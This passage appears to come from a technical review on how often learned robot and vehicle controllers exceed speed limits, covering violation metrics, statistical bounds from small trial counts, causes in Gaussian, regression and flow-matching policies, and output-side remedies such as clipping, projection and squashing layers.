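# Speed-limit violations by learned controllers: how often they occur and what reduces them

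## Learned controllers, speed limits and how a violation is counted

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. Its inputs may be camera images, joint angles or the positions of nearby cars. Its output is a movement, or numbers that other software uses to compute one. Engineers train most policies in one of two ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, often those of a person steering the robot by remote control. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes those that earned a high score more likely. Both kinds of policy run on robot arms, legged machines and cars.

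A motor has a top speed, a laboratory may cap the speed of an arm that works near people, and a road has a posted limit. A conventional motion planner takes such limits as part of the problem it solves, but a learned controller, or policy, usually does not. Unless the designer builds a bound into the output layer, a neural network can output too large a value, and even a bounded output can lead to excessive speed if it is a force. Researchers therefore have to measure how often policies exceed their limits, but the published figures are hard to compare, largely because they count different things.

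### What the network outputs

The simplest design is the regression policy, which *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a deterministic map from observation to action, trained by minimising the squared distance to the demonstrated action. The best such map returns the average of the demonstrators' actions in each situation, or the median if training uses absolute instead of squared error.

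Pan and colleagues contrast these with generative policies, which represent a distribution of actions and sample from it, so the same situation can produce different movements. An autoregressive transformer, the architecture behind language models, generates discrete tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. A decoder then converts the tokens into continuous motion; FAST is a common scheme for that conversion. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of several passes until an action remains.

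A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, but learns which direction to move to get from the noise to an action. In training, the designer blends a demonstrated action $a$ with noise $z$ to get $a_t = ta + (1-t)z$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a - z$ from the blend. To act, the policy draws new noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted directions to $t=1$, in nine steps in most of Pan and colleagues' experiments. Researchers call these directions a velocity field, where "velocity" means a rate of change in the space of possible actions, not the robot's speed.

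*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, states that diffusion and flow matching capture several strategies without averaging them, but that neither guarantees a physically feasible motion.

Reinforcement learning on machines with continuous motion mostly produces Gaussian policies, in which the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each number in the action. The spread of the curve may be fixed or learned. Training draws actions at random from the curve to explore, but engineers often use only the centre on the finished robot. This choice affects the violation count, because if the number is a speed and the centre is just under the cap, nearly half of the random draws exceed the cap.

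A model can fit more than one of these labels. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes token, regression and flow-matching heads (a head is the last part of a network, which produces the output) that all map a vision-language model's internal representation to robot actions. Some models use two of them in turn, including π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence built to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A second survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), explains that π0.5 learns first on FAST tokens and gains a flow-matching part only in a later stage of training. The flow-matching part produces the movements sent to the robot.

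The physical meaning of a policy's outputs matters to a speed limit at least as much as how the policy produces them. Some policies return a single action, while others return a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it queries the network again. In both cases, each output value may be a velocity, a position, a displacement or a torque.

A speed limit is easy to apply when the controller outputs velocities, because it bounds each number separately. The π0.5 variant in *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026), which was run on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot, outputs joint velocities. When the controller outputs positions, or waypoints, the speed depends on the difference between successive ones. A joint that goes from $q_t$ to $q_{t+1}$ in a step of length $\Delta t$ moves at an average speed of $|q_{t+1}-q_t|/\Delta t$. Two successive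 waypoints can therefore be too far apart even when every waypoint is within its permitted range. For this reason, *ActSafeGuard* (2026), which sets speed bounds on the twelve arm joints of a two-armed robot, treats a velocity limit as a constraint that couples actions across time.

When a controller outputs displacements of the hand, calculating the joint speeds takes a further step. The diffusion policy in *Muninn* (2026) returns a small change in the hand's position and orientation every 50 milliseconds, and the joint speeds are known only after inverse kinematics, the calculation that finds joint angles for a given hand pose. A torque output doesn't specify a speed, so the resulting speed depends on the physics. A single action can also combine different kinds of command. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a bicycle robot whose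 policies, in their general form, return five numbers fifty times a second. The robot's software treats one as a speed for the rear wheel and the other four as joint positions.

### From output to motion

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the output of π0.5 becomes motion on a Franka arm. The policy takes in camera images, joint angles and the instruction, and returns a chunk of 15 joint waypoints spaced one fifteenth of a second apart, which covers one second of motion. In the standard set-up, which the paper uses as its baseline, the robot carries out about the first eight waypoints before a new chunk replaces the rest. Software limits each waypoint to within 0.2 radians of the joint's current position, then holds it as the target for one fifteenth of a second. A controller running a thousand times a second computes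 a torque from the gap between the target and measured positions, subtracts a damping term that grows with speed, and caps the result at the torque limits. The robot's firmware monitors this process, and a safety reflex stops the arm when the motion goes too far.

Researchers can determine speed at three points on this path. *Generated speed* is the speed in the network's plan, here the distance between two waypoints divided by a fifteenth of a second. *Commanded speed* is the speed in the signal sent to the motor controllers, after any software has altered the plan. *Executed speed* is the speed of the joint or vehicle, as measured by sensors.

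Generated and commanded speed part company wherever software intervenes. In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), the experimenters let no joint of a six-jointed Piper arm move more than 0.05 radians per control tick. When the model requests more, the software shrinks all six displacements by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the movement. Suppose the model asks for 0.10 radians on one joint and 0.04 on another. The software halves both and sends 0.05 and 0.02. The generated motion broke the limit and the commanded motion kept it. (A cap in radians per tick becomes a cap on speed only once the length of the tick is known.)

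The 0.2-radian rule in Moon and colleagues' baseline looks similar, but it limits how far a target can get ahead of the arm and does not enforce the speed limit. A joint that covered the full 0.2 radians in a fifteenth of a second would average 3.0 radians per second, above the 2.62 that the firmware allows the slowest joints. Even so, when Moon and colleagues removed the rule, the arm went into its safety reflex in four of five episodes of a rubbish-clearing task.

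Commanded and executed speed differ because a motor controller follows its target imperfectly. Bhattacharya and colleagues logged both over 20 trials. None of the 130,361 executed joint readings exceeded the arm's speed limits, and the fastest reached 77% of its limit. Commanded speeds did exceed the limits, in 0.08% of joint readings where their method used an unmodified sample from the policy and in 2.0% where it had shifted the plan at the last moment to clear an obstacle. The arm stayed within its limits because the controller tracked only part of each commanded step before the next one came. This lag also left the hand about 50 millimetres short of each commanded waypoint, enough for a collision-free plan to end in contact.

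The number of violations counted from executed speed depends on the motor controller as much as on the policy. A stiff controller carries out excessive speed commands that a soft one would smooth out. Moon and colleagues found that with stiffer gains, their baseline triggered the safety reflex even at half the pace. Executed speed can also exceed the commanded speed, for instance when an arm catches up with a target or a vehicle rolls downhill.

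Planned and executed motion can differ even in simulation. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *DiRecT* that a planned trajectory may satisfy every constraint while the rollout, the execution of that plan, breaks one, because the planner's learned model of the dynamics differs from the environment's. A count of generated speeds may also include steps that the robot never takes. If the robot executes only the first eight of fifteen waypoints, a violation at the twelfth is a flaw in the plan but is never executed.

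### Motor limits, software caps and road limits

A motor's hardware sets a top speed that the motor cannot exceed. If a controller commands a higher speed, the motor falls behind the command. This limit varies, because a motor's top speed drops with its supply voltage. On a robot whose battery supplies at most 58.8 volts, Bokser and colleagues measured voltage drops of up to 20 volts while the robot jumped onto a table.

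A software cap is a limit someone has chosen, which may protect gears and bearings, as the Piper rule does, or people within reach. It is usually below what the motor could do, so a machine can exceed it. During training, Bokser and colleagues end a simulated episode if a torque command exceeds the motor's rating or if a wheel exceeds what they regard as a safe operating speed. The training treats the two limits alike, but only the torque limit comes from the motor. Which violations are possible depends on where the cap is applied in the control chain. *Muninn*'s arm enforces joint-velocity limits before it sends a command, so if that code works properly, only the generated motion can exceed them.

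Many experiments cap speed to make the problem hard rather than to protect anything. If the cap is low enough, a policy can violate it on every step without ever reaching the motor limit. Violations also depend on which part the cap applies to. A shoulder joint turning at 2 radians per second moves a hand 0.8 metres away at 1.6 metres per second, so an arm can stay within all its joint limits and still exceed a limit on hand speed.

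A legal road limit differs from both. It changes from street to street, and the car has to get it from a map or a sign. The car is nearly always physically able to exceed it, and the human drivers whose records serve as training data do exceed it.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold at every step. Bhattacharya and colleagues define it by a set of permitted actions, so an action either satisfies the constraint or violates it. A soft constraint, such as a preference for holding a full cup upright, is a penalty that the system tries to keep low but may trade against other aims. A task can contain both. In a block-pushing experiment, Giaretta and colleagues impose a maximum velocity as a hard constraint and use a soft constraint to encourage two robots to take different paths.

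A speed limit can be hard in the problem without the method treating it as hard. A common approach turns the limit into a penalty on high speeds, which discourages speeding but doesn't rule it out. Bokser and colleagues use such penalties for some purposes, including a general penalty on high velocity, but they end the training episode at the first violation of a critical limit. Each further step earns a positive reward on average, so a policy that breaks the limit loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. This is a strong incentive, but it applies during training in simulation and doesn't restrict what the network can output on the physical robot.

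Research on safe reinforcement learning uses "constraint" in an even weaker sense. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a budget $b$. If the budget is above zero, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the speed cap many times. Single runs can also go well over the budget, because it applies only to the expected total.

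### Measures of violation

These measures apply to $N$ runs with a speed cap $c$, where run $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and has speed $v_{i,t}$ at step $t$. The *step violation rate* is the number of steps with $v_{i,t} > c$ divided by the total number of steps. The *trajectory safety rate* is the share of runs in which no step exceeds the cap. *Violation magnitude* is the excess $v_{i,t} - c$, in physical units or as a fraction of $c$, and papers may report its mean or its maximum. *Duration* is how long the speed stays continuously above the cap.

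Suppose a robot makes 10 runs of 100 steps each under a cap of 1.0 metres per second. It exceeds the cap on 20 steps, which fall in 4 of the runs, and its highest speed is 1.15 metres per second. The step violation rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Violations occur in 40% of the runs, so the trajectory safety rate is 60%. The worst excess is 15%. Readers who see only one of these figures will form quite different opinions of the robot depending on which one they see.

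Counting joint readings instead of steps can lower the rate further. If the limit applied to each of seven joints separately, and one joint exceeded it on each of the 20 bad steps, the rate would be 20 out of 7,000 joint readings, or under 0.3%. Bhattacharya and colleagues report percentages of this type. The duration of violations can't be worked out from the totals alone. If each of four runs has five bad steps, those five could be one long violation or five short ones, and the time they take depends on the length of a step. The driving benchmark nuPlan's speed-limit score combines how far the limit is exceeded with how long.

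Different measures can also rank methods differently. Giaretta and colleagues tested planners that steer a ball through a maze with added obstacles, and reported both the share of runs without a collision and the average number of steps spent inside an obstacle. These are position violations, but speed violations can be counted the same way. In the broader of their two mazes, a planner with no protection entered an obstacle in every one of 100 runs, for 46 steps on average. Adding an augmented Lagrangian correction raised the share of collision-free runs to 8%, but also raised the average to 73 steps. In the narrower maze, a planner that repeatedly projects its plan onto the permitted set had 78% collision-free runs and an average of 37 steps inside obstacles. All of those steps must come from the other 22 runs, which therefore averaged about 170 each. Neither reported figure alone shows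 how badly those runs failed.

### What zero violations prove

Researchers often report that they saw no violations at all. How much this proves depends on the number of independent trials. If each trial has probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

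Thirty trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 10%, and a hundred with 3%. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that fewer than one in a thousand contains a violation. Tests on physical robots are far smaller. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran each method 10 times in each of two layouts, and most of Moon and colleagues' conditions have 30 episodes. Estimates from counts above zero are just as imprecise at this scale. If 4 out of 10 runs contain a violation, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 12% to 74%.

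Successive time steps are not independent, so they should not be counted as separate trials. A machine has mass, so its speed at one moment nearly determines its speed a few milliseconds later, and violations come in clusters. In the worked example, 2% of steps were violations, yet 60% of runs had none. If the violations had fallen at random, only $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of runs would have had none.

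The Franka data contain zero violations in 130,361 joint readings from 20 trials. If the readings were independent, this would put the violation rate below 0.0023% of readings, but they plainly are not. Counted by trial, the same data allow up to 14% of trials to contain a violation. The trial is the safer unit, although even trials are not fully independent when they repeat the same layout. Both bounds apply only to conditions like those of the test. Where software clamps every command below the cap, a count of zero violations in the commands follows from the code, and the statistics add little.

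### The Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks

Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues' suite of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes a widely used count of speed violations. Its velocity tasks use standard bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The faster a body moves, the more reward it collects, but above a threshold speed it also incurs a cost. The best policy under a strict cap therefore runs as close to the threshold as it can.

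Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page assigns a cost of 1 to each step above the speed threshold and 0 to every other step. Speed is $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$ for bodies that can move in the plane and $|v_x|$ for those that can only move along a line. For the swimmer, which moves by swinging from side to side, only speed along the forward axis counts. The total cost of an episode is the number of steps above the threshold, and dividing it by the number of steps in the episode gives the step violation rate.

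Safety-Gymnasium's designers set each threshold at 50% of the top speed that an agent reached after training without a speed limit, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One version of the documentation lists one million training steps, and the other lists ten million. Either way, a well-trained policy that ignores the cost will probably exceed the threshold for most of an episode. High violation rates for unconstrained policies on these tasks therefore follow from how the designers chose the threshold, and do not predict how often such a policy would break a limit chosen for other reasons.

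The speed thresholds also changed between versions of the tasks. The swimmer's rose almost fivefold and the humanoid's fell by 40%, so violation counts from the two versions can't be compared.

| Robot | Threshold, version 0 | Threshold, version 1 | Length of a step (s) | Duration of 25 steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
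| Half-cheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | – | – |

The usual budget for an episode's total cost is 25, which *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses, among others. A full episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so a policy can exceed the speed limit on 2.5% of them and still count as satisfying the constraint. At the step lengths in the table, which come from *V-OCBF* (2025), this budget allows the hopper a fifth of a second over the limit and the half-cheetah more than a second.

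A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't reflect the size of a violation, so a body one per cent over the threshold gets the same cost as one at twice the threshold. *V-OCBF* replaces the binary signal with the margin $\ell = V_{\text{threshold}} - V_{\text{current}}$, which is negative when the body is speeding, and its absolute value is then the excess speed.

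## Why a policy trained without constraints exceeds a speed cap

Ordinary training gives a network no information about the speed cap, because the training score doesn't depend on the cap unless the designer includes it. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) notes that a flow model's training data may also lie outside the permitted set. Violations therefore have several causes, each with a different remedy.

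### Random outputs

Suppose a Gaussian policy outputs a speed directly. In units of the cap, its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so the cap lies two standard deviations above the mean. The chance of exceeding it on any one step is

$$P(v>1) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-0.9}{0.05}\right) = 1-\Phi(2) \approx 2.3\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1-0.977^{100}$, or about 90%. Lowering the mean to 0.85 cuts the step rate to 0.13%, but 13% of runs still contain a violation.

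The calculation assumes that the mean is constant and that the noise is independent at each step. If the noise changes slowly, 2.3% of steps still exceed the cap, but the violations cluster, so fewer runs contain one. If the robot uses only the mean, it moves at 0.9 on every step and noise no longer causes violations.

A policy trained only on actions within a speed cap can still exceed it. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which every target action lies between −1 and 1, with most close to −1 and a smaller cluster further inside the range. A Gaussian fitted with the usual criterion, forward KL divergence, is wide enough to cover both clusters, and 18.8% of its probability falls outside the range. Fitting with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also penalises probability where the target has none, reduces this to 3.3%.

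A Gaussian "can produce values of an arbitrary magnitude" (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020), so designers usually bound the output. They may clip each draw, squeeze it into the range −1 to 1 with the tanh function, or replace the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers only a finite interval. Clipping at the cap in the example would put 2.3% of the commands exactly on it. *SOMA* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot that moves objects, uses a Beta distribution because this pile-up at the limits weakens the training signal there.

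A bound on the network's output prevents speeding only if it is at or below the cap. If the output can reach the motor's top speed and the cap is half that speed, the policy can still command any speed in the upper half of its range. Bounded policies may even tend to output values at the ends of their range, a tendency that *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) studies in policies trained with PPO.

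### Why a smooth flow never gives zero probability

A flow-matching policy starts from Gaussian noise, which has positive density everywhere. Suppose the policy's velocity field is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Then exactly one path passes through each point, and that path can be traced backwards.

Take any action $a^*$ above the cap and follow its path back to the noise value $z^*$ from which it came. Noise values close to $z^*$ lead to actions close to $a^*$, which are also above the cap. The Gaussian gives that small neighbourhood of $z^*$ a positive probability, so the policy has a positive probability of speeding. If $f$ is the whole map from noise to action and $p_0$ the density of the noise, the density of the actions is

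$$p(a) = p_0\big(f^{-1}(a)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}}{\partial a}\right| > 0 .$$

*Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) states the general condition that the outputs cover every point the noise's region maps to, plus the boundary of that set.

The argument rules out a guarantee that the policy stays under the cap, but it doesn't show how often the policy exceeds it. If the map were $f(z) = 0.8 + 0.02z$, reaching the cap would take a draw ten standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. The argument fails if the policy always starts from the same noise value, because the policy then returns only one action per observation.

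A policy can exceed a speed cap even when its actions are clipped to the range of its training data. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) scales each action dimension so that the smallest and largest values in the data become −1 and 1, and clips predictions to that range at every denoising step for numerical stability. This limits each dimension to its fastest demonstrated value, which may be above the cap. Separate bounds on each dimension are also looser than a cap on overall speed. If the demonstrations reach the cap along $x$ and along $y$ but never both at once, clipping still permits both at once, which gives a speed of 1.41 times the cap.

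### Imitated violations

Suppose people demonstrate a movement at 0.8 of the cap 90% of the time and at 1.1 the rest of the time, and nothing the policy senses distinguishes the two cases. A generative policy that reproduced this distribution perfectly would speed on 10% of steps. A regression policy trained on squared error would output the average,

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.1 = 0.83,$$

and would never speed. With absolute error it would output the median, 0.8.

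The sampler's trajectory safety rate depends on how often it draws a new speed. When it draws one speed and keeps it for the whole run, 90% of runs have no violation, but when it draws independently at each of 100 steps, almost every run has at least one.

Regression loses its advantage when more than two thirds of the demonstrations run at 1.1. The average then exceeds the cap, so the regression policy speeds on every step, while the sampler speeds only as often as the demonstrators did. Regression also loses its advantage when the observation shows whether the demonstrators would speed up. For example, if people speed up only when the table is clear and the camera shows the table, the best prediction for a clear table is 1.1, and both kinds of policy copy the violation.

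This second exception may be common. Pan and colleagues argue that robot datasets rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, because the observations have many dimensions and the demonstrations are few. Real samplers may also produce a much narrower range of actions than the perfect one. When Pan and colleagues replaced a flow policy's random action with the mean of 64 draws, success fell only from 97% to 95% on a block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a precise insertion task. These figures measure task success, so the policy's speeds could still fall on both sides of a cap without harming the task.

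Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. They estimated how many distinct groups of actions the demonstrations contain for similar observations. The average was at most 1.23 on each of five simulation benchmarks, so averaging and sampling should differ less on such data than in the example.

### When averaging fails

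The 0.83 is safe because every speed from zero to the cap is permitted. These speeds form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, so any average of its points is also in the set. Velocities of limited magnitude form a convex set in any number of dimensions. The limit on successive waypoints, $|x_{t+1}-x_t| \le c\,\Delta t$, is also convex, so an average of whole plans that satisfy it satisfies it too. The average may still be useless. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right at the same speed, their average is standing still.

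Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously between 0.4 and 0.6 of its speed cap, so the engineers forbid that band, leaving two separate ranges of permitted speeds. If half the demonstrations run at 0.3 of the cap and half at 0.7, all of them are safe, but the regression policy outputs their average, 0.5, and breaks the rule at every step. A policy that sampled perfectly from the demonstrated speeds would never break the rule, because it would only choose 0.3 or 0.7.

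Datres and colleagues give inverse kinematics as the standard example in robotics. An arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. On a physical surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, their regression policy averaged the two and failed in every attempt. Another policy learned only one way and succeeded in 85% of attempts, so a policy can do well without reproducing every option.

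Smooth generative policies have a milder form of the same problem. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that a flow from single-peaked noise to separate clusters must put some probability in the empty space between them. The amount depends on how sharply the flow can switch from one cluster to the next. In simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes, Datres and colleagues found that roughly half of the noise values between those for two routes produced invalid paths, and the policies succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. With two or four routes, the transitions were sharper and the policies succeeded in at least 99% of runs. This effect doesn't cause violations of an ordinary speed cap, because any speed between two permitted speeds is also below the cap.

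### Waypoints and differences

When a policy outputs positions, small errors can become large errors in speed. Let each waypoint have an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ along one axis. Speed depends on the difference between two waypoints, so the variances add and the speed error has standard deviation

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t} = \frac{1.41 \times 0.01\ \text{m}}{0.1\ \text{s}} \approx 0.14\ \text{m/s}$$

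for errors of 1 centimetre and waypoints a tenth of a second apart. If the errors are Gaussian and the intended motion is 0.9 metres per second along that axis, under a cap of 1.0, the plan exceeds the cap on 24% of steps. Halving the time step doubles the speed error. Errors on all three axes also push the total speed up on average, and a plan for a hand that should stay still would show a mean speed of 0.23 metres per second.

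This result depends heavily on the assumption that the waypoint errors are independent. If all the waypoints are 1 centimetre too far to the left, the speed is exactly right. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.99, the speed error falls to 0.014 metres per second. A network that outputs a whole chunk at once may well produce errors this smooth, but the next chunk comes from a new query and may not line up with the last. A mismatch of 2 centimetres, covered in a fifteenth of a second, adds 0.3 metres per second. The jump can be larger if a generative policy generates a different route at each query. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could represent both left and right turns, but could also be inconsistent between them in city traffic.

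A planned position may also be physically out of reach. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) defines a state's reachable set as every state that a permitted action can lead to in one step. A diffusion model that generates states doesn't guarantee that each is in the reachable set of the one before. Generating actions and letting the physics determine the states avoids this problem, but action sequences are less smooth and harder to predict, so the plans tend to be worse. Generating actions also doesn't enforce a software speed cap, because a robot can often reach states that require it to exceed the cap.

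### Fitting error and integration error

*PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a flow can leave the permitted region even when its noise and training data lie inside. *Fitting error* is the gap between the field the network learned and the exact one. *Numerical integration error* comes from following the field in a limited number of steps.

Designers can't simply train fitting error away, because a model without it would reproduce its training data and generate nothing new. According to *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026), the field that minimises the training loss exactly carries almost every noise value to a training example. (This field becomes extremely steep near the end, so the full-support argument doesn't apply to it.) *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) finds that image models generate new examples precisely when a network of limited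 size fails to match the exact field. This mismatch smooths the field, which can produce a sensible new movement but also one slightly faster than any demonstration. The risk of exceeding the cap depends on how far below it the demonstrations run. If the cap is 1 and the fitted speeds scatter around the demonstrated speed with a standard deviation of 0.02, they almost never exceed the cap when the demonstrations run at 0.8, but do so 16% of the time when they run at 0.98.

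Integration error has a less obvious effect. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) shows that an optimally trained flow is equivalent to an optimal denoiser. At time $t$ and blend $x$, the exact field is

$$b_t(x) = \frac{m_t(x)-x}{1-t},$$

where $m_t(x)$ is the average of the demonstrated actions, each weighted by how probable it is given the blend. At $t=0$ the blend is pure noise and contains no information about the action, so $m_0$ is the plain average. A policy that takes one full step from there outputs $z + (m_0 - z) = m_0$. In the example of the imitated violations this is 0.83, exactly what the regression policy outputs. With two equal steps, and speeds scaled to run from −1 to 1, the flow exceeds the cap about 1.2% of the time. As the number of steps grows, the rate approaches the demonstrators' 10%. Coarse integration therefore reduces violations in this case.

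The last step from any $t$ to 1 likewise lands on $m_t(x)$. If every demonstration stays within a convex limit, following the exact field in simple straight steps gives a result that does too. Ma and colleagues prove a closely related result for flows that start inside the permitted set. Integration error can cause a violation only if the set is non-convex, the learned field is inexact or the stepping rule is different. A large last step is risky with an inexact field because no later step can correct its error. Ma and colleagues observed violations from both sources in a maze, where the limits were on position.

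### Average error and unfamiliar states

A low prediction error on held-out demonstrations doesn't establish that violations are rare. Consider three policies with the same root-mean-square error, 0.02 of the cap:

| Demonstrated speed | Policy's output | Steps above the cap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 on every step | 0% | – |
| 0.95 | 0.95 on 99% of steps, 1.15 on 1% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 on every step | 100% | 1% |

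The training loss averages error over steps and penalizes going too slowly as much as going too fast, while a violation depends on the error at a single step and the distance to the cap. If every demonstration stays at least a margin $m$ below the cap, a violation requires an error larger than $m$, so the violation rate is at most the mean squared error divided by $m^2$. For a root-mean-square error of 0.02 and a margin of 0.05, this bound is 16% of steps, which is too weak to be of much use, and without a margin there is no bound.

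Even this bound covers only situations like those in the demonstrations. A running policy's errors affect its next inputs and can carry it into states for which it has no training examples. Suppose a policy outputs a position every tenth of a second and tries to return to the demonstrated path in one step. If a push moves the hand 5 centimetres off that path, the correction alone requires a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

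Pan and colleagues tested behaviour in such states by disturbing demonstrated trajectories and measuring how far each policy's actions differed from the experts' actions nearby. Regression and flow policies had the same error on held-out demonstrations, but the flow policies stayed closer to the experts' actions after a disturbance. The regression policies were also more sensitive to changes in their observations, by a factor of two on the block-pushing task and about 1.2 on the insertion task. A more sensitive policy changes its action more after the same disturbance, which could make sudden, fast corrections more likely, but Pan and colleagues didn't measure speed.

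## What clipping, projection and safety filters can guarantee

A designer can limit a policy's speed without knowing why it speeds, by adding a function after the network that changes any output that is too fast. This works however badly the network was trained, but the guarantee covers only the quantity that the function bounds. Commanded velocity is simple to bound, while a bound on the machine's actual speed also depends on its brakes, its motor controller and how early the correction starts.

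### Clipping and projection

Clipping limits each component of the output separately. With a bound of $c$ on each axis,

$$\operatorname{clip}(v_i) = \min\big(\max(v_i,-c),\,c\big).$$

Clipping each velocity component separately allows any velocity within a square in two dimensions, or a box in more, while a cap on total speed allows any velocity within a disc or a ball. If both limits are 1, the velocity (0.9, 0.9) passes the clip unchanged, although its speed is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.9^2} = 1.27$. Shrinking the clipping bound to about 0.71 would fit the square inside the disc, but the machine could then never go faster than that along either axis.

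Projection returns the permitted velocity nearest to the original. For a ball centred on zero, that is the original velocity scaled down:

$$P(v) = v\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|v\|}\right).$$

This radial scaling turns (0.9, 0.9) into (0.71, 0.71), which has a speed of 1 and the same heading. Clipping can change the heading. For example, it turns (1.5, 0.5) into (1, 0.5), which points 27 degrees from the first axis instead of 18, so a hand that should follow a straight line leaves it.

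When each joint has its own limit, the permitted changes form a box, and a ball fitted inside it excludes some of them. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) gives a formula for the difference in volume. One of its tasks uses a simulated four-legged body whose joint commands may change by at most 0.2 per step on four joints and 0.5 on the other four. By the formula, the box has about 2,500 times the volume of the largest ball inside it. This ratio exaggerates the practical loss, since a joint moving alone is restricted to 0.2 instead of 0.5 at worst, but the ball does hold every joint to the smallest limit.

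For a policy that outputs waypoints, a designer can clip each waypoint to within reach of the last or project the whole plan onto the nearest one that obeys the speed limit. Suppose a joint starts at 0 and may move 1 unit per step, and the plan puts it at 0.5 and then at 2.5. Clipping leaves the first waypoint alone and cuts the second to 1.5. Projection moves the first waypoint to 1.0, which lets the second reach 2.0. The joint then ends 0.5 units from its intended position, compared with 1 unit under clipping.

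Projection onto a convex set also never moves two outputs further apart, so a small change in the network's output stays small after projection. This fails for a non-convex set, such as the permitted speeds of the machine that must avoid the band from 0.4 to 0.6. An output of 0.49 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.51 becomes 0.6, so a policy whose output fluctuates around 0.5 makes the machine switch abruptly between those speeds.

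### Squashing functions

A squashing function compresses every possible output into the permitted range, so no output needs cutting. Liao and colleagues describe spherical radial squashing, an earlier method that does this for a ball of radius $R$:

$$a = R\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+\|u\|^2}}.$$

Here $u$ is the network's raw output and can be any vector. The length of $a$ is always below $R$. To fit a box, Liao and colleagues apply the same formula to each joint separately and measure from the joint's previous command:

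$$a_i = a_i^{\text{prev}} + R_i\,\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{1+u_i^2}}.$$

The radius $R_i$ is the smaller of the joint's rate limit and its distance to the end of its permitted range. The commanded step therefore never exceeds the rate limit or puts the commanded position out of range.

Unlike clipping, squashing alters outputs that were already permitted. With a cap of 1, a raw speed of 0.5 becomes 0.45 and a raw speed of 1 becomes 0.71. Adding the function to a finished policy would therefore slow every movement, so designers build it in before training. Reaching 95% of the cap takes a raw output $u$ of about 3, where a small change in $u$ has only 3% of the effect it has at zero, so training signals are weak near the cap. With clipping, they vanish beyond the cap, because a small change in the raw output there doesn't change the command.

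### Layers for linear constraints

Many speed limits become linear constraints on the output, with coefficients that depend on the situation. Suppose a policy outputs a hand velocity $v$, and a person stands in the direction $n$, a vector of length 1. A limit of 0.25 metres per second on the speed of approach is the constraint $n^\top v \le 0.25$, and $n$ changes as the person moves. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the formula that earlier work in control theory used for a single constraint $a^\top y \le b$ on an output $y$:

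$$P(y) = y - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\max\big(0,\ a^\top y - b\big).$$

The last factor is the amount of the violation, and the formula subtracts that amount from the velocity in the direction of $a$. If the person stands along the first axis, the velocity (0.9, 0.3) becomes (0.25, 0.3).

Several constraints are harder, because correcting one can violate another. HardNet handles constraints of the form $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$ with

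$$P(y) = y + A^{+}\Big[\max(0,\ b^l - Ay) - \max(0,\ Ay - b^u)\Big],$$

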